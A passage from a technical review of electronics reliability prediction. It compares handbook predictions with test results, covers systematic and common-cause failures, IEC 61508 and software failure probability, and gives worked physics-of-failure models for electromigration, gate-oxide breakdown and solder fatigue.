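Failures in a test can also differ from failures in service. A development test deliberately includes new equipment that still has its early faults, while Bellinger and colleagues selected equipment that was already mature. AMSAA's survey combined results from tests and service, so some of the predictions it found optimistic might prove more accurate after a few years of corrections to the equipment.

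Comparisons from the 2020s are scarce. Gaonkar compared FIDES predictions of mean time to failure for three components with their characteristic lives (the time by which 63.2 percent had failed) in published laboratory tests rather than in the field.

| Component | Test conditions | FIDES prediction (hours) | Test result (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tantalum capacitor | 85°C, 85 percent humidity, 7.9 volts | 1.3 million | 760 |
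| White LED | 110°C, 85 percent humidity, no power | 1 million | 721 |
| Blue LED | 120°C, 70 percent humidity, 20 milliamps | 16 million | 719 |

The predictions are between about 1,400 and 22,000 times too high. Gaonkar concludes that FIDES gives inaccurate and misleading results. Her strongest evidence is that the FIDES model for tantalum capacitors has no term for humidity, which is known to damage them. Better information about the supplier would not have made the capacitor prediction accurate, because even the most pessimistic settings for manufacturing and process quality gave a prediction of 500,000 hours.

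But the tests were designed to destroy the components quickly. The capacitor ran at 25 percent above its 6.3-volt rating, and FIDES excludes failures known to come from overstress. FIDES also assumes that a component has not yet reached wear-out, but the capacitor's Weibull shape parameter of about 1.6 indicates a rising failure rate. The results show that engineers should not use FIDES to predict the outcome of such tests, but they provide little evidence about its accuracy for a capacitor at its rated voltage in a dry cabinet.

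### Which comparisons people publish

The published cases probably overstate the typical error, because an engineer who finds that a handbook was about right has little reason to write a paper about it. According to Peter and colleagues, one of the main reliability conferences has included a paper on disparities between predictions and results roughly every year since the mid-1980s. The appendix's table of 14 results does not include Derr's eight car modules, which had much smaller errors.

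Selective reporting may also explain part of the contrast between commercial and defense equipment. A manufacturer can readily publish evidence that its products last longer than predicted, as Tandem did, but would be much less willing to announce that they fail ten times as often as predicted. The Army, as the buyer, had no such reason to hide its contractors' bad predictions, and its analysts already opposed the handbook. AMSAA staff and co-authors at the University of Maryland reported both the radio results and the defense survey, so these sources are not independent, although the test results came from the Army and other agencies.

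The 1968 study is less exposed to this problem. Its sponsor wanted to improve the predictions rather than abolish them, and the team chose equipment partly because parts lists, contractor predictions and failure records were available for it. Even so, choosing mature equipment with good records probably favored well-run programs, and it would have excluded any new system that the Air Force canceled for failing too often.

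## Failures that a sum of part failure rates leaves out

A radio can fail while every part in it still works, for example because a signal reaches a circuit too late or a technician connects a cable wrongly. MIL-HDBK-217 leaves out these failures. How much they lower the MTBF depends on the share of all failures that parts cause, which was less than a quarter in surveys from the 1990s.

### Random and systematic failures

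A *random hardware failure* comes from degradation inside one item. Nobody can predict when a particular capacitor will short out, but a large batch has a failure rate. A *systematic failure* comes from a fault in the design, specification, software or manufacturing process, and it recurs whenever the same conditions arise. Replacing the unit with an identical one doesn't prevent the failure, because the new unit has the same fault.

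Electronics Cooling describes a systematic failure in radio-frequency amplifiers at Westinghouse. As the amplifiers warmed up and cooled down, a wire rubbed against the package until its insulation wore through, causing a short circuit. The remedy was better design, better quality or inspection. The amplifiers may have failed at different ages, so someone who saw only the repair log could have mistaken the failures for random ones.

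With systematic failures added, the failure rate of a series system is roughly

$$\lambda_{\text{system}} = \sum_i N_i\,\lambda_i + \lambda_{\text{systematic}}$$

and a parts list determines only the sum. Suppose that two companies build a radio from the same parts, with a predicted MTBF of 2,000 hours, and that one company makes a timing error that locks up its radio every 200 hours on average. The handbook gives both radios the same MTBF, but the faulty design will run for only about 180 hours between failures.

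Some systematic failures get into the handbook's rates by accident. Electronics Cooling points out that a component may fail because someone damaged it in storage, overstressed it after installation or chose the wrong component for the job. If field records list these as part failures, the compilers include the effects of other companies' mistakes in the part's base failure rate. The prediction is then too pessimistic for a careful company, and it still doesn't account for the particular mistakes that a careless company makes.

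### What the surveys of causes found

*The history of reliability prediction* (Denson, 1998) attributed 22 percent of failures in electronic systems to parts, and *Predicting the Reliability of Electronic Equipment* (Pecht and Nash, 1994) attributed 16 percent. Peter and colleagues reprint both breakdowns of failure causes, but Denson's adds up to only 80 percent and Pecht and Nash's to 72 percent.

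The 20 percent missing from Denson's figures is very probably failures for which nobody found a defect. *A Recommendation for Specifying Better DoD System Reliability Requirements* (Nicholls, 2012) gives a fuller breakdown from the successor to the center where Denson worked. This breakdown agrees with Denson's figures and includes a further 20 percent for "no defect". *A new system-reliability assessment methodology* (Denson, Keene and Caroli, 1998) also lists "no defect found" as a cause of failure.

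| Cause | Denson, as reprinted (%) | Nicholls (%) | Pecht and Nash, as reprinted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 22 | 22 | 16 |
| Design | 9 | 9 | 21 |
| Manufacturing | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Induced by operators, maintenance or other outside causes | 12 | 12 | – |
| Wear-out | – | 9 | – |
| Software | – | 9 | – |
| System management | – | 4 | – |
| Other | 22 | – | 17 |
| No defect found | – | 20 | – |
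| Total | 80 | 100 | 72 |

Peter and colleagues describe Denson's "other" category as software, management and similar causes, but in the fuller breakdown 9 of its 22 percentage points appear to be wear-out, which is a physical failure of the hardware. Random part failures and wear-out therefore make up 31 percent together. The 28 percent missing from Pecht and Nash's column could include both induced failures and cases without a defect, since the column has no entry for either.

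Nicholls attributes the figures to a study of about 200 electronic systems on nine types of military aircraft. *Programs for Reliability Modeling and Analysis*, a set of university lecture notes from UHCL, lists similar figures as the default weights in PRISM, a program meant to account for these causes by grading a company's processes. The notes describe the weights as industry averages from surveys. PRISM's weights have no software category. If software is removed from Nicholls's breakdown, parts make up 24.2 percent of the rest, compared with 24.3 percent in PRISM. The two sets of figures probably share much of their data, so they should not count as independent surveys.

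#### The decline of part failures

Peter and colleagues report that parts caused about half of the failures in certain avionics systems in 1971, a figure that comes from Pecht and Ramappan's *Are Components Still the Major Problem* (1992). Citing Pecht and Nash, they report that the share was almost negligible in a 1990 analysis of avionics that had been in service for two to eight years.

A large fall in the share of failures caused by parts is plausible, because parts improved so much in between. If part failure rates fell by a factor of ten and other failure rates stayed the same, the share would drop from 50 to 9 percent. But "almost negligible" is hard to reconcile with Denson's 22 percent or the 16 percent in Pecht and Nash's own breakdown.

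Part of the disagreement may come from how failures are categorized. Pecht and Ramappan discuss confusion in failure data between the mechanism of a failure, its location and the stage of production at which it originated. One engineer might classify a cracked solder joint as a part failure, and others as a manufacturing or design failure. The decline in part failures is therefore more believable than the exact percentages.

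#### Failures without a defect

A unit can fail in service and still be labeled "no defect found" when it is tested. *No Fault Found events in maintenance engineering Part 2* (Khan, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) cites an aerospace survey that ranked intermittent faults as the main cause of such cases and software as one of the least likely. Vibration can break an electrical contact for less than a microsecond, and the unit then works normally on the test bench. A tin whisker, a thin metal filament that grows from a plated surface, can cause a short circuit and then melt. The problem may be growing, since *A Survey of Electronics Obsolescence and Reliability* reports that highly miniaturized electronics increasingly develop intermittent faults as their components degrade.

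Other cases are systematic. Khan and colleagues also cite studies of car electronics that traced most such cases to poor soldering and board assembly or to design flaws. Two units with incompatible timing may work together for years until slight wear exposes the problem, and a technician may then plausibly but wrongly blame the age of a component.

The 20 percent therefore contains an unknown mixture of causes. If all of it were physical degradation, the hardware share in Nicholls's breakdown would rise from 31 to 51 percent. The surveys are good evidence that random part failures are a minority, but weaker evidence that most failures have no physical cause.

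#### The effect on a reliability requirement

Nicholls uses the breakdown to defend prediction methods, which he thinks people wrongly blame when military systems miss their targets. (His employer, Quanterion, sells failure-rate data.) Suppose a military user needs an MTBF of 100 hours and the contractor designs the hardware to achieve exactly that. If hardware causes 31 percent of failures, the user will see an MTBF of only 31 hours. This could explain a prediction that is about three times too high.

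His remedy is to require a hardware MTBF of 323 hours so that the system reaches 100 hours. But this works only if the other causes of failure become rarer in the same proportion. In his example, those causes alone produce a failure every 45 hours on average. Raising the hardware's MTBF to 323 hours without changing anything else would increase the system's MTBF from 31 to about 39 hours. Even if the hardware never failed, the system's MTBF would be only 45 hours.

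### Common-cause failures

Systematic faults are most harmful in systems with backup units. Suppose either of two units can complete a mission alone, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both units fail in one mission in a million.

Now suppose that a fraction $\beta$ of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable both units at once, such as a cooling failure or a mistake by a maintenance crew. The probability that both units fail is then approximately

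$$P = \beta p + \left[(1-\beta)\,p\right]^2$$

With $\beta$ at 5 percent, this is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about one mission in 19,600. The system fails 51 times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

Adding a third unit lowers the probability by less than 2 percent if the shared causes disable all three. Better parts help only if they also make the shared causes rarer. Shared causes produce most system failures when $\beta$ is larger than $p$, so in this example the system's failure probability doubles if one failure in a thousand has a shared cause. An engineer would need records of several thousand failures to measure such a small share, and few products have them.

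For identical software, $\beta$ can be close to 1. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into flight after both of its inertial reference systems, which track the rocket's position and movement, shut down. Both ran the same software, reused from Ariane 4. On the new rocket's faster path, a value related to horizontal velocity became too large for the software to convert. The backup failed for the same reason as the main unit, although neither had a broken part.

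### How IEC 61508 treats the two kinds of failure

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant. It has four *safety integrity levels*, with level 4 the strictest. At level 3, a safety function that operates only rarely must have an average probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of failing when needed. For a function that operates continuously, the rate of dangerous failures must be between 10 and 100 FIT.

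Engineers check the hardware against these targets with a calculation that combines the failure rates of the parts, the fraction of faults that automatic tests detect, the time between manual tests and an allowance for common-cause failures. An annex to the standard contains a scoring method for this allowance. The method considers factors such as the physical separation of the units and gives values of $\beta$ between 0.5 and 10 percent.

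For systematic failures, the standard requires development practices such as reviews, coding rules, testing methods and control of changes, instead of a calculated failure rate. Its recommendations become stronger at higher levels. For example, the 2010 edition makes no recommendation for or against using formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software) to specify software requirements at level 1, but highly recommends them at level 4.

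A level 3 rating for software means that the developers followed level 3 practices, not that anyone has shown the software to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If the hardware of a shutdown system fails in 1 of every 2,000 demands, the hardware meets the level 3 target. But if a software fault also blocks 1 demand in 200, the system as a whole fails in about 1 demand in 180, which meets only level 2.

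This arrangement is sensible because reviews and change control can remove faults that a sum of part rates misses, and a made-up software failure rate would only add false precision. But a record that developers followed good practices doesn't show how the program behaves. The standard's numerical targets become ten times stricter with each level, but it supplies no data to show that systematic failures become ten times rarer. It makes a partial exception for existing software with a long record of use, and an annex describes how to estimate a failure probability from that record.

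### Whether software can have a failure probability

The basic argument against assigning software a failure probability is that software doesn't degrade. Given the same state and input, a program does the same thing every time, so a fault is either present or absent, and it's unclear what would be random.

Supporters reply that the inputs are random. IEEE defines software reliability as the probability that software will not cause a system failure for a specified time under specified conditions, and it notes that this depends on how people use the system as well as on its defects. If $q(x)$ is the probability that a user gives the program input $x$, and $F$ is the set of inputs that it handles wrongly, the probability of failure per use is

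$$p = \sum_{x \in F} q(x)$$

The probabilities $q(x)$ describe the *operational profile*, the mix of inputs and conditions the system is exposed to in use. Suppose a navigation program fails whenever an aircraft crosses the 180-degree meridian. The same program will fail on one flight in five for an airline that crosses the meridian on a fifth of its flights, and never for an airline that flies only within Europe.

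A capacitor's failure rate also depends on its use, so this dependence alone doesn't rule out assigning software a failure probability. The more serious difficulty is that a program can handle one number correctly and crash on the next. A capacitor fails at almost the same rate at 48°C as at 47°C, so engineers can adjust its rate with a smooth temperature factor, but no general pi factor converts a software failure probability from one operational profile to another.

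Developers normally correct a fault after they find it, so the failure count applies to a version that nobody uses any more. The correction may also introduce new faults. The National Research Council warns that fixes made late in development often cause problems at interfaces because engineers fail to identify all the effects of the change. Even if no faults are corrected, demonstrating a very low failure probability takes an impractical amount of failure-free testing, as it does for very reliable parts.

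If an analyst refuses to give a failure rate for software and leaves it out of the sum, the prediction is the same as if that rate were zero, which is probably the least realistic value available. A rough estimate can also help a designer decide whether to spend money on a second computer or on more software testing.

There is a good case for giving software a failure probability when the program version is fixed, the operational profile is stated and enough use has been recorded. The case is much weaker for a generic rate that an analyst takes from other programs and adds to a parts list. Few methods offer such a rate. PTC's *Entering PRISM Software* states that, of the prediction models in the company's reliability tool, only PRISM and 217Plus have one for software components.

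### Whether physics of failure does better

Physics of failure can reveal some systematic faults because its models include materials, dimensions and loads. If a designer makes a solder joint too thin, the model shows more strain in each temperature cycle and a shorter life. The designer can correct the joint before production, so the failure is not repeated in every unit.

However, an analyst can only model a failure they have thought of. A wear model could have predicted how long the insulation in the Westinghouse amplifiers would last, but only if someone had noticed that the wire could touch the package.

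The method also relies on correct requirements. According to Electronics Cooling, the customer may specify the temperatures, vibration and other conditions used in the stress analysis. If the customer specifies 40°C for equipment that will run at 60°C, the analyst will calculate its life for the wrong environment. This is a realistic risk when a product moves between uses, as did one Westinghouse radar that served in a fighter, in a bomber and on a ship's mast.

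Nicholls credits physics of failure with covering only wear-out, which accounts for 9 percent of failures. This seems too low, since the design and manufacturing categories must include some physical faults, such as weak joints. If the method could predict every failure in the parts, wear-out, design and manufacturing categories, it would cover 55 percent of failures. The true figure must be lower, because design failures also include timing errors and other logic faults. The method does not cover software failures, management failures or most mistakes by operators and maintenance crews.

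An analyst can account for a common cause of failure, such as heat or vibration that two units share, by applying the same stress to the models of both. But Peter and colleagues, who strongly favor physics of failure, acknowledge that it may be limited in combining results for a complex system with competing and common-cause failure modes.

The National Research Council recommended replacing MIL-HDBK-217 with physics of failure and validated models, but it didn't expect these methods to deal with software. It recommended that independent experts review the architecture of software-intensive systems. It also recommended that designers consider hardware, software and human factors together to find failures caused by their interaction.

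## Models of failure mechanisms: electromigration, oxide breakdown and solder fatigue

To follow the National Research Council's advice, an engineer needs a validated model of each mechanism that can break a part. Electromigration, oxide breakdown and solder fatigue are among the most thoroughly studied mechanisms in electronics, and engineers still use equations from 1969 for two of them. Physical reasoning suggests the form of each equation, and tests supply the constants. The predictions can be wrong by a factor of ten or much more when engineers apply the equations outside the test conditions.

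### Electromigration

In electromigration, electrons push the atoms of a metal line from the cathode (the negative end) towards the anode (the positive end). In a copper line, barriers at the ends stop the atoms from leaving, so the atoms pile up at the anode and the metal at the cathode comes under tension. When the tension reaches a critical value, a void forms and starts to grow. Sapatnekar (2026), in *Toward Accurate, Large-scale Electromigration Analysis and Optimization in Integrated Systems*, explains that the lining of a copper line still carries current around a small void, so engineers typically count the line as failed when its resistance rises by 10 percent.

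#### Black's equation

In 1969 James Black published an equation for the median life of such a line:

$$t_{50} = \frac{A}{j^{\,n}}\exp\left(\frac{E_a}{kT}\right)$$

Here $j$ is the current density, $T$ the absolute temperature and $k$ Boltzmann's constant. Laboratories find the constants $A$, $n$ and $E_a$ by running straight test lines at high currents and at temperatures that can exceed 300°C, where the lines fail within hours. On logarithmic scales, the slope of median life against current density gives the exponent $n$. The slope of the logarithm of life against $1/T$ gives the activation energy $E_a$, and $A$ scales the predicted life. For copper, *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of chip reliability, gives 1 to 2 for $n$ and 0.8 to 1.2 eV for $E_a$.

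Black derived his equation with $n = 2$, which is also the value for the time a void takes to form. In a long line, the tension at the cathode grows with the square root of time:

$$\sigma(t) = 2G\sqrt{\frac{\kappa t}{\pi}}, \qquad t_{\text{void}} = \frac{\pi\,\sigma_c^2}{4\,G^2\kappa}$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the critical tension, $\kappa$ describes how easily atoms move and $G$ is proportional to the current density. Doubling the current therefore makes a void form four times sooner. Once the void exists, it grows at a speed roughly proportional to the current, so the time it needs to reach a given size varies as $1/j$. An $n$ of 2 thus corresponds to lines that spend most of their lives without a void, and an $n$ of 1 to lines in which a void forms early and grows slowly.

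The difference matters because tests use much higher currents than chips do. Suppose a test at 300°C and ten times the normal current density gives a median life of 5 hours, and the chip will run at 105°C. If the activation energy is 0.9 eV, the lower temperature lengthens life by a factor of about 12,000. The lower current lengthens it by another factor of 10 if $n$ is 1, or 100 if $n$ is 2. The predicted median life is therefore 69 years if $n$ is 1, or 690 years if $n$ is 2.

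A chip has a great many wires and the designer is worried about the first ones to fail, so even lives as long as these may not be enough. Electromigration lives usually follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms are normally distributed). If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.5, one wire in a million fails within 6.4 years when $n$ is 1, and within 64 years when $n$ is 2. Only the second figure would meet a ten-year requirement. The activation energy can matter even more. In this example, varying it from 0.8 to 1.2 eV changes the predicted life by a factor of 65.

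Engineers cannot identify the stage that limits a line's life from the fitted exponent $n$ alone. *A Biased Resistor Network Model for Electromigration Failure and Related Phenomena* cites a proof by Tammaro and Setlik that $n$ can lie between 1 and 2 even when void formation limits the life. It also finds that $n$ can differ between lines that lose heat at different rates, because the current heats the metal.

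If life is the sum of the two stages, $a/j^2 + b/j$, the first term dominates at low currents, so $n$ should be closer to 2 there. *Chip-Level Electromigration Reliability Evaluation with Multiple On-Die Variation Effects* (2017) describes general agreement on the opposite pattern, with $n$ close to 1 at low current densities and rising to 2 at high ones. Heating by the current may explain the difference. A high current makes the line hotter than its surroundings, which shortens its life further, so an analyst who ignores the extra heat will fit too large an $n$. Using that value at normal currents would make the predicted life too long.

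#### The short-line effect

Black's equation has no term for line length, although a short enough line may never fail. Blech found that the end of an aluminum strip drifted only if the strip was longer than a critical length. According to *A Critical Review on the Electromigration Effect, the Electroplastic Effect* (2019), the product of the critical length and the current density was constant, and it was larger when silicon nitride covered the strip.

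Short lines can survive because atoms piling up at the anode create a back-stress that opposes the push from the electrons. When the two balance, the stress falls linearly from a tension of $GL/2$ at the cathode to an equal compression at the anode, where $L$ is the length of the line. No void forms if $GL/2$ is below the critical tension, and since $G$ is proportional to the current density $j$, this sets an upper limit on $jL$. Dingari and Heskett (2026), in *Solute-Aware Stochastic Korhonen Model of Electromigration in Wide vs Near-Bamboo Al-Cu Lines*, calculated a limit of 936 amperes per centimeter for aluminum lines with blocked ends, or a length of 4.7 micrometers at 2 million amperes per square centimeter. In their simulations, all lines shorter than 4 micrometers survived and all those of 5 micrometers or more failed.

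Blech's limit applies to a single segment, but most wires on a chip have several, with different currents. Suppose electrons flow through two segments of equal length, first at a current density of $j$ and then at $2j$. The stress falls by $\beta jL$ along the first segment and $2\beta jL$ along the second, where $\beta = G/j$. Electromigration moves atoms without creating or destroying any, so the average stress along the wire must stay at zero. This gives

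$$\sigma_{\text{cathode}} = 1.25\,\beta jL, \qquad \sigma_{\text{middle}} = 0.25\,\beta jL, \qquad \sigma_{\text{anode}} = -1.75\,\beta jL$$

The highest tension is in the segment with the lower current. An engineer who checked the segments separately would calculate maximum tensions of only 0.5 and 1.0 times $\beta jL$, so both could pass while the wire failed. Sapatnekar notes that in measurements on real wires, the segment nearer the cathode fails sooner even if it carries less current.

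*A New, Computationally Efficient "Blech Criterion" for Immortality in General Interconnects* (2021) extends the criterion to wires with many segments. But even a correct calculation of the final stress can miss a failure because, as Sapatnekar points out, the stress in one segment may exceed the critical value before stress from neighboring segments arrives and lowers it. An engineer therefore has to calculate how the stress changes over time.

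#### Newer chips

These corrections matter more in newer designs. Packages that hold several chips side by side or in a stack carry larger currents and run hotter, and electromigration can also damage the tiny solder bumps and vertical connections between the chips. Yet Sapatnekar reports that design checks still mostly use Black's equation and Blech's limit, because the physics-based methods have not moved from research into practice. Few researchers have measured the constants those methods need. In one recent attempt, researchers fitted two of them, $\sigma_c/\beta$ and $\kappa$, to measured lives of single-segment lines.

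Current in signal wires keeps reversing, and the reverse current moves some of the atoms back. Designers therefore subtract a fraction $r$, another fitted constant, of the average reverse current density from the average forward current density before they use Black's equation.

In the newest chips, some power lines are only a few metal grains wide, so the arrangement of the grains affects how long the lines last. Dingari and Heskett studied this effect in aluminum lines containing copper, which are still important in high-temperature electronics. They simulated populations of lines with random grains, fitted Black's equation to void formation times at 250 and 300°C, and used the fit to predict the median time at lower temperatures and currents.

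For some lines with 2 percent copper, the predicted lifetimes were up to 2.33 times too long. Copper slows the movement of aluminum, but at high temperatures more of the copper dissolves and drifts away from the cathode. In one set of lines, the apparent activation energy was 0.89 eV between 250 and 300°C but only 0.68 eV between 150 and 200°C. The error was not apparent from the fitted exponent, which stayed close to 2. At the lowest current, by contrast, lines only about one grain wide lasted 22 to 7,300 times longer than predicted, because many of them failed in a different way.

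These are comparisons between Black's equation and a more detailed simulation. But the simulation also differed from experiment, with simulated times 16 to 805 times shorter than the failure times in the laboratory tests used for comparison. Dingari and Heskett attribute most of this gap to void growth, which their simulation leaves out.

### Oxide breakdown

A film of insulating oxide separates a transistor's gate from the channel it controls. Voltage across the film gradually creates defects until the film suddenly conducts. The film is so thin that small voltages produce very strong electric fields. One volt across 2 nanometers is a field of 5 million volts per centimeter (5 MV/cm).

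#### Three laws that fit the same tests

Engineers measure breakdown by applying a constant raised voltage to many small test devices and recording when each one fails. They then need a law to convert the result to the voltage of a working chip. The three main candidates for the time to breakdown are

$$t = A\,e^{-\gamma E}, \qquad t = B\,e^{H/E}, \qquad t = C\,V^{-n}$$

where $E$ is the field and $V$ the voltage. (*Extending Silicon Lifetime* lists a fourth, based on the square root of the field.) The first law, the E model, assumes that the field helps heat to break bonds in the oxide. In the 1/E model, electrons crossing the film release positive charges called holes on the far side, and these cause damage when they enter the oxide. The third is a power law in the voltage, which determines the energy of the electrons that arrive. Suehle, in *Ultra-Thin Gate Oxide Reliability*, reviews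 evidence for such a voltage-driven process in very thin films.

The table shows that a short test provides little evidence about which law is right. The constants are illustrative ($\gamma$ = 2.89 centimeters per megavolt, $H$ = 350 MV/cm and $n$ = 31.8), chosen so that all three curves have the same value and slope at 11 MV/cm.

| Field (MV/cm) | E model | Voltage power law | 1/E model |
|---|---|---|---|
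| 12 | 0.055 seconds | 0.063 seconds | 0.071 seconds |
| 11 | 1 second | 1 second | 1 second |
| 10 | 18 seconds | 21 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 8 | 1.6 hours | 7 hours | 42 hours |
| 5 | 13 months | 2,500 years | 1.2 billion years |

Between 10 and 12 MV/cm, the predictions of the E and 1/E models differ by no more than a third, which the scatter between devices could easily hide. At 5 MV/cm they differ by a factor of about a billion. Suehle, in *Metrology Development at NIST for Characterizing Wear-out and Reliability*, puts the gap at more than ten orders of magnitude at low fields.

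#### Longer tests

Testing at lower fields can distinguish the E model from the 1/E model, but the devices then take much longer to fail. NIST shortened these tests by heating 22-nanometer oxides to as much as 400°C, using a water-cooled probe. Suehle reports that the 1/E model fitted the results above 7 MV/cm but not below, where the E model fitted better. This is strong evidence against relying on the 1/E model below 7 MV/cm, though it assumes that heat speeds up breakdown without changing its cause.

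Tests on thinner oxides gave a different result. In *Is the power-law model applicable beyond the direct tunneling regime?*, researchers fitted several laws to results from tests on a 6.1-nanometer oxide lasting up to 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. They then ran much longer tests on packaged devices, and those results matched the voltage power law but neither of the exponential laws.

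A better-fitting curve doesn't prove that its physical explanation is right, as Suehle acknowledges. *Field Acceleration for Oxide Breakdown* (2000), from Bell Labs, gives an example. The existing version of the hole theory predicted a 1/E law, but data at low voltages looked more like the E model. Some researchers proposed a different mechanism, while the Bell Labs paper examines whether a more accurate calculation of hole injection could resolve the conflict. If so, the original mechanism could still be right even though its equation was wrong. This mattered in practice because the E model led to very pessimistic predictions for future oxides.

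#### Percolation

Percolation theory explains why identical devices fail at different times. Imagine the oxide as a grid of tiny cells, with $N$ columns that are each $m$ cells tall. Defects appear in random cells, and the oxide breaks down when they fill a whole column and so connect its two faces. If each cell is defective with probability $p$, the fraction of devices that have failed is

$$F = 1 - (1 - p^m)^N \approx 1 - e^{-N p^m}$$

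If $p$ grows in proportion to $t^{\alpha}$, the failure times follow a Weibull distribution with shape parameter $\alpha m$. A thinner oxide has shorter columns and a lower shape parameter, so its failure times are more spread out.

Oxide area also matters more when the film is thin. An oxide with 10,000 times the area has 10,000 times as many columns, and its characteristic life is shorter by a factor of $10{,}000^{1/(\alpha m)}$. This factor is less than 5 when the shape parameter $\alpha m$ is 6, but about 460 when it is 1.5. Since a chip has far more oxide than a small test device, an engineer who gets the shape parameter wrong can make a serious error even with the right voltage law.

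Percolation theory describes how many defects a breakdown needs, not how quickly voltage creates them, so it cannot be used to determine which voltage law is correct. It did, however, help researchers test the laws. Large devices fail sooner than small ones, so researchers can test them at lower voltages in the same time and convert the results to a common area. Such tests on oxides 1 to 5 nanometers thick showed that life becomes more sensitive to voltage as the voltage falls, which is consistent with a power law but not with an exponential law with a constant $\gamma$.

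Very thin oxides also make it harder to tell when a device has failed. In one standard test that Suehle describes, the current jumped when oxides of 5 and 10 nanometers broke down, but showed no visible jump at 3 nanometers. Electrical noise is a better indicator because it can increase more than ten-thousandfold while the current rises by only 10 percent. The industry has since replaced silicon dioxide with other insulators in many chips, and each new material needs its own tests.

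### Solder fatigue

A component and the circuit board beneath it expand by different amounts when they warm up, and the solder joints between them absorb the difference. Repeated heating and cooling shears the joints back and forth until they crack.

For a joint of height $h$ at a distance $L$ from the center of the component, the shear strain in each cycle is roughly

$$\Delta\gamma \approx \frac{L\,\Delta\alpha\,\Delta T}{h}$$

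where $\Delta\alpha$ is the difference between the expansion coefficients. Take a ceramic component whose corner joints are 5 millimeters from its center and 0.1 millimeters high, on a board that expands by 9 parts per million more for each degree. A swing of 100 degrees moves the two ends of the joint 4.5 micrometers apart, a strain of 4.5 percent. A swing of 40 degrees produces 1.8 percent.

The *Coffin-Manson* relation, which came from research on metal fatigue in the 1950s, gives the number of cycles to failure as

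$$N_f = C\,(\Delta\gamma_p)^{-m}$$

where $\Delta\gamma_p$ is the part of the strain that permanently deforms the metal, and $C$ and $m$ are fitted constants. The relation has no term for time, although solder slowly deforms under a constant load, a process called creep. A common lead-free solder, SAC305, melts at about 217°C, so a room at 20°C is already at 60 percent of its absolute melting temperature. Creep is considerable at such temperatures.

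#### The Norris-Landzberg equation

Norris and Landzberg (1969), in *Reliability of Controlled Collapse Interconnections*, dealt with this problem for the solder bumps that IBM used to connect chips. Their equation adds the number of cycles per day $f$ and the highest temperature in the cycle, and compares a test with normal use:

$$\frac{N_{\text{use}}}{N_{\text{test}}} = \left(\frac{\Delta T_{\text{test}}}{\Delta T_{\text{use}}}\right)^{1.9}\left(\frac{f_{\text{use}}}{f_{\text{test}}}\right)^{1/3}\exp\left[1414\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{max,use}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{max,test}}}\right)\right]$$

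The ratio is the acceleration factor, measured in cycles. If the strain is proportional to the temperature swing, the dimensions of the joint cancel out and the engineer doesn't need to know them. Laboratories find the constants by putting sets of identical assemblies through different temperature cycles and comparing how many cycles it takes for half the joints to fail.

In this example, a test cycles boards between 0 and 100°C once an hour, with 20 minutes at each extreme. In use, the equipment goes from 20 to 60°C once a day and stays hot for eight hours. The first calculation below uses the original constants.

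The second uses constants that Pan and colleagues fitted to lead-free solder in 2005, when manufacturers were preparing for European restrictions on lead. The exponent of the temperature swing is 2.65 and the constant in the exponential term is 2,185. The frequency term is replaced by the ratio of the time spent hot in each test cycle to the time spent hot in each use cycle, $(t_{\text{test}}/t_{\text{use}})^{0.136}$.

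| Term | Tin-lead constants | Lead-free constants |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature swing, 100 against 40 degrees | 5.70 | 11.34 |
| Highest temperature, 100 against 60°C | 1.58 | 2.02 |
| Frequency, or time spent hot, a ratio of 1 to 24 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Acceleration factor | 3.1 | 14.9 |
| Life in use if the boards last 1,000 test cycles | 8.5 years | 41 years |

An engineer who used the old constants for a lead-free board would predict about a fifth of the life that the refitted equation gives. Using the new constants for a tin-lead board would make the prediction almost five times too long. The table assumes 1,000 test cycles for both materials, so it shows that the same test result implies a different predicted life for each, not that lead-free joints last longer.

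The frequency term is also easy to get wrong because articles print the ratio in opposite ways, as readers noted in a discussion on Accendo Reliability. One reader pointed out that the ratio is inverted when an author replaces frequency with time per cycle. Inverting it by mistake in the tin-lead calculation would raise the predicted life from 8.5 to 71 years.

#### Limits of the refit

The new constants do not apply to every lead-free board. In *Acceleration Factors for Lead-Free Solder Materials*, Salmela (2007) found that Pan's version did not fit another researcher's data very well. Chip Scale Review (2020) lists separate constants for several lead-free alloys.

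The type of assembly can matter as much as the alloy. Darveaux (2005), in *Effect of Assembly Stiffness and Solder Properties on Thermal Cycle Acceleration Factors*, used a simplified model to show that modest changes in assembly stiffness greatly change the stress and strain in the solder. The dimensions then no longer cancel out of the acceleration factor. Libot and Milesi (2025), in *A New Efficient Thermomechanical Reliability Model for Lead-Free Solder Joints*, therefore advise against using Norris-Landzberg constants for assemblies or test cycles unlike those used to fit them.

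In their own tests, they held boards at the extreme temperatures for 15, 30 or 120 minutes per cycle. For joints that lasted more than 100 cycles, life tended to level off as the holds grew longer, whereas the equation assumes that it keeps falling. The table's correction for an eight-hour day may therefore be too large. Without it, the lead-free acceleration factor would be 23 instead of 14.9.

Other models calculate the strain in the joint directly. Engelmaier's is quick to use and popular with designers, but it also had to be refitted for lead-free solder. In *Solder Creep-Fatigue Model Parameters for SAC & SnAg Lead-Free Solder Joint Reliability*, Engelmaier gave new parameter values based on accelerated temperature cycling and regretted that nobody had repeated Roger Wild's classic tin-lead experiments with the new alloys.

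Libot and Milesi set out to build a model that accounts for the shape of the solder joint and needs no correction factor like the one in Engelmaier's model. They stretched samples of SAC305 at five temperatures, measured how quickly the stress relaxed, and measured the stiffness and expansion of the board materials. They still needed more than 100 temperature cycling results to calibrate and check the model.

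Such fits can vary widely. Libot and Milesi cite two earlier models that relate life to the energy the solder absorbs in each cycle, one with an exponent of −1 and the other with an exponent of −2.6. Halving the energy would double the predicted life in the first model and multiply it by about six in the second.

### What a mechanism model needs

The three mechanisms have little physics in common, but their models all need the same things:

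- **A known site.** The analyst has to know where the damage will occur, such as the cathode end of a wire, the oxide under a gate or the corner joint of a component.
- **A measurable stress at that site.** For these mechanisms it is the current density, the voltage or the change in temperature, usually together with the local temperature.
- **A rate law with a range of validity.** The law converts the stress into a time or a number of cycles, and tests have to show where it stops working.
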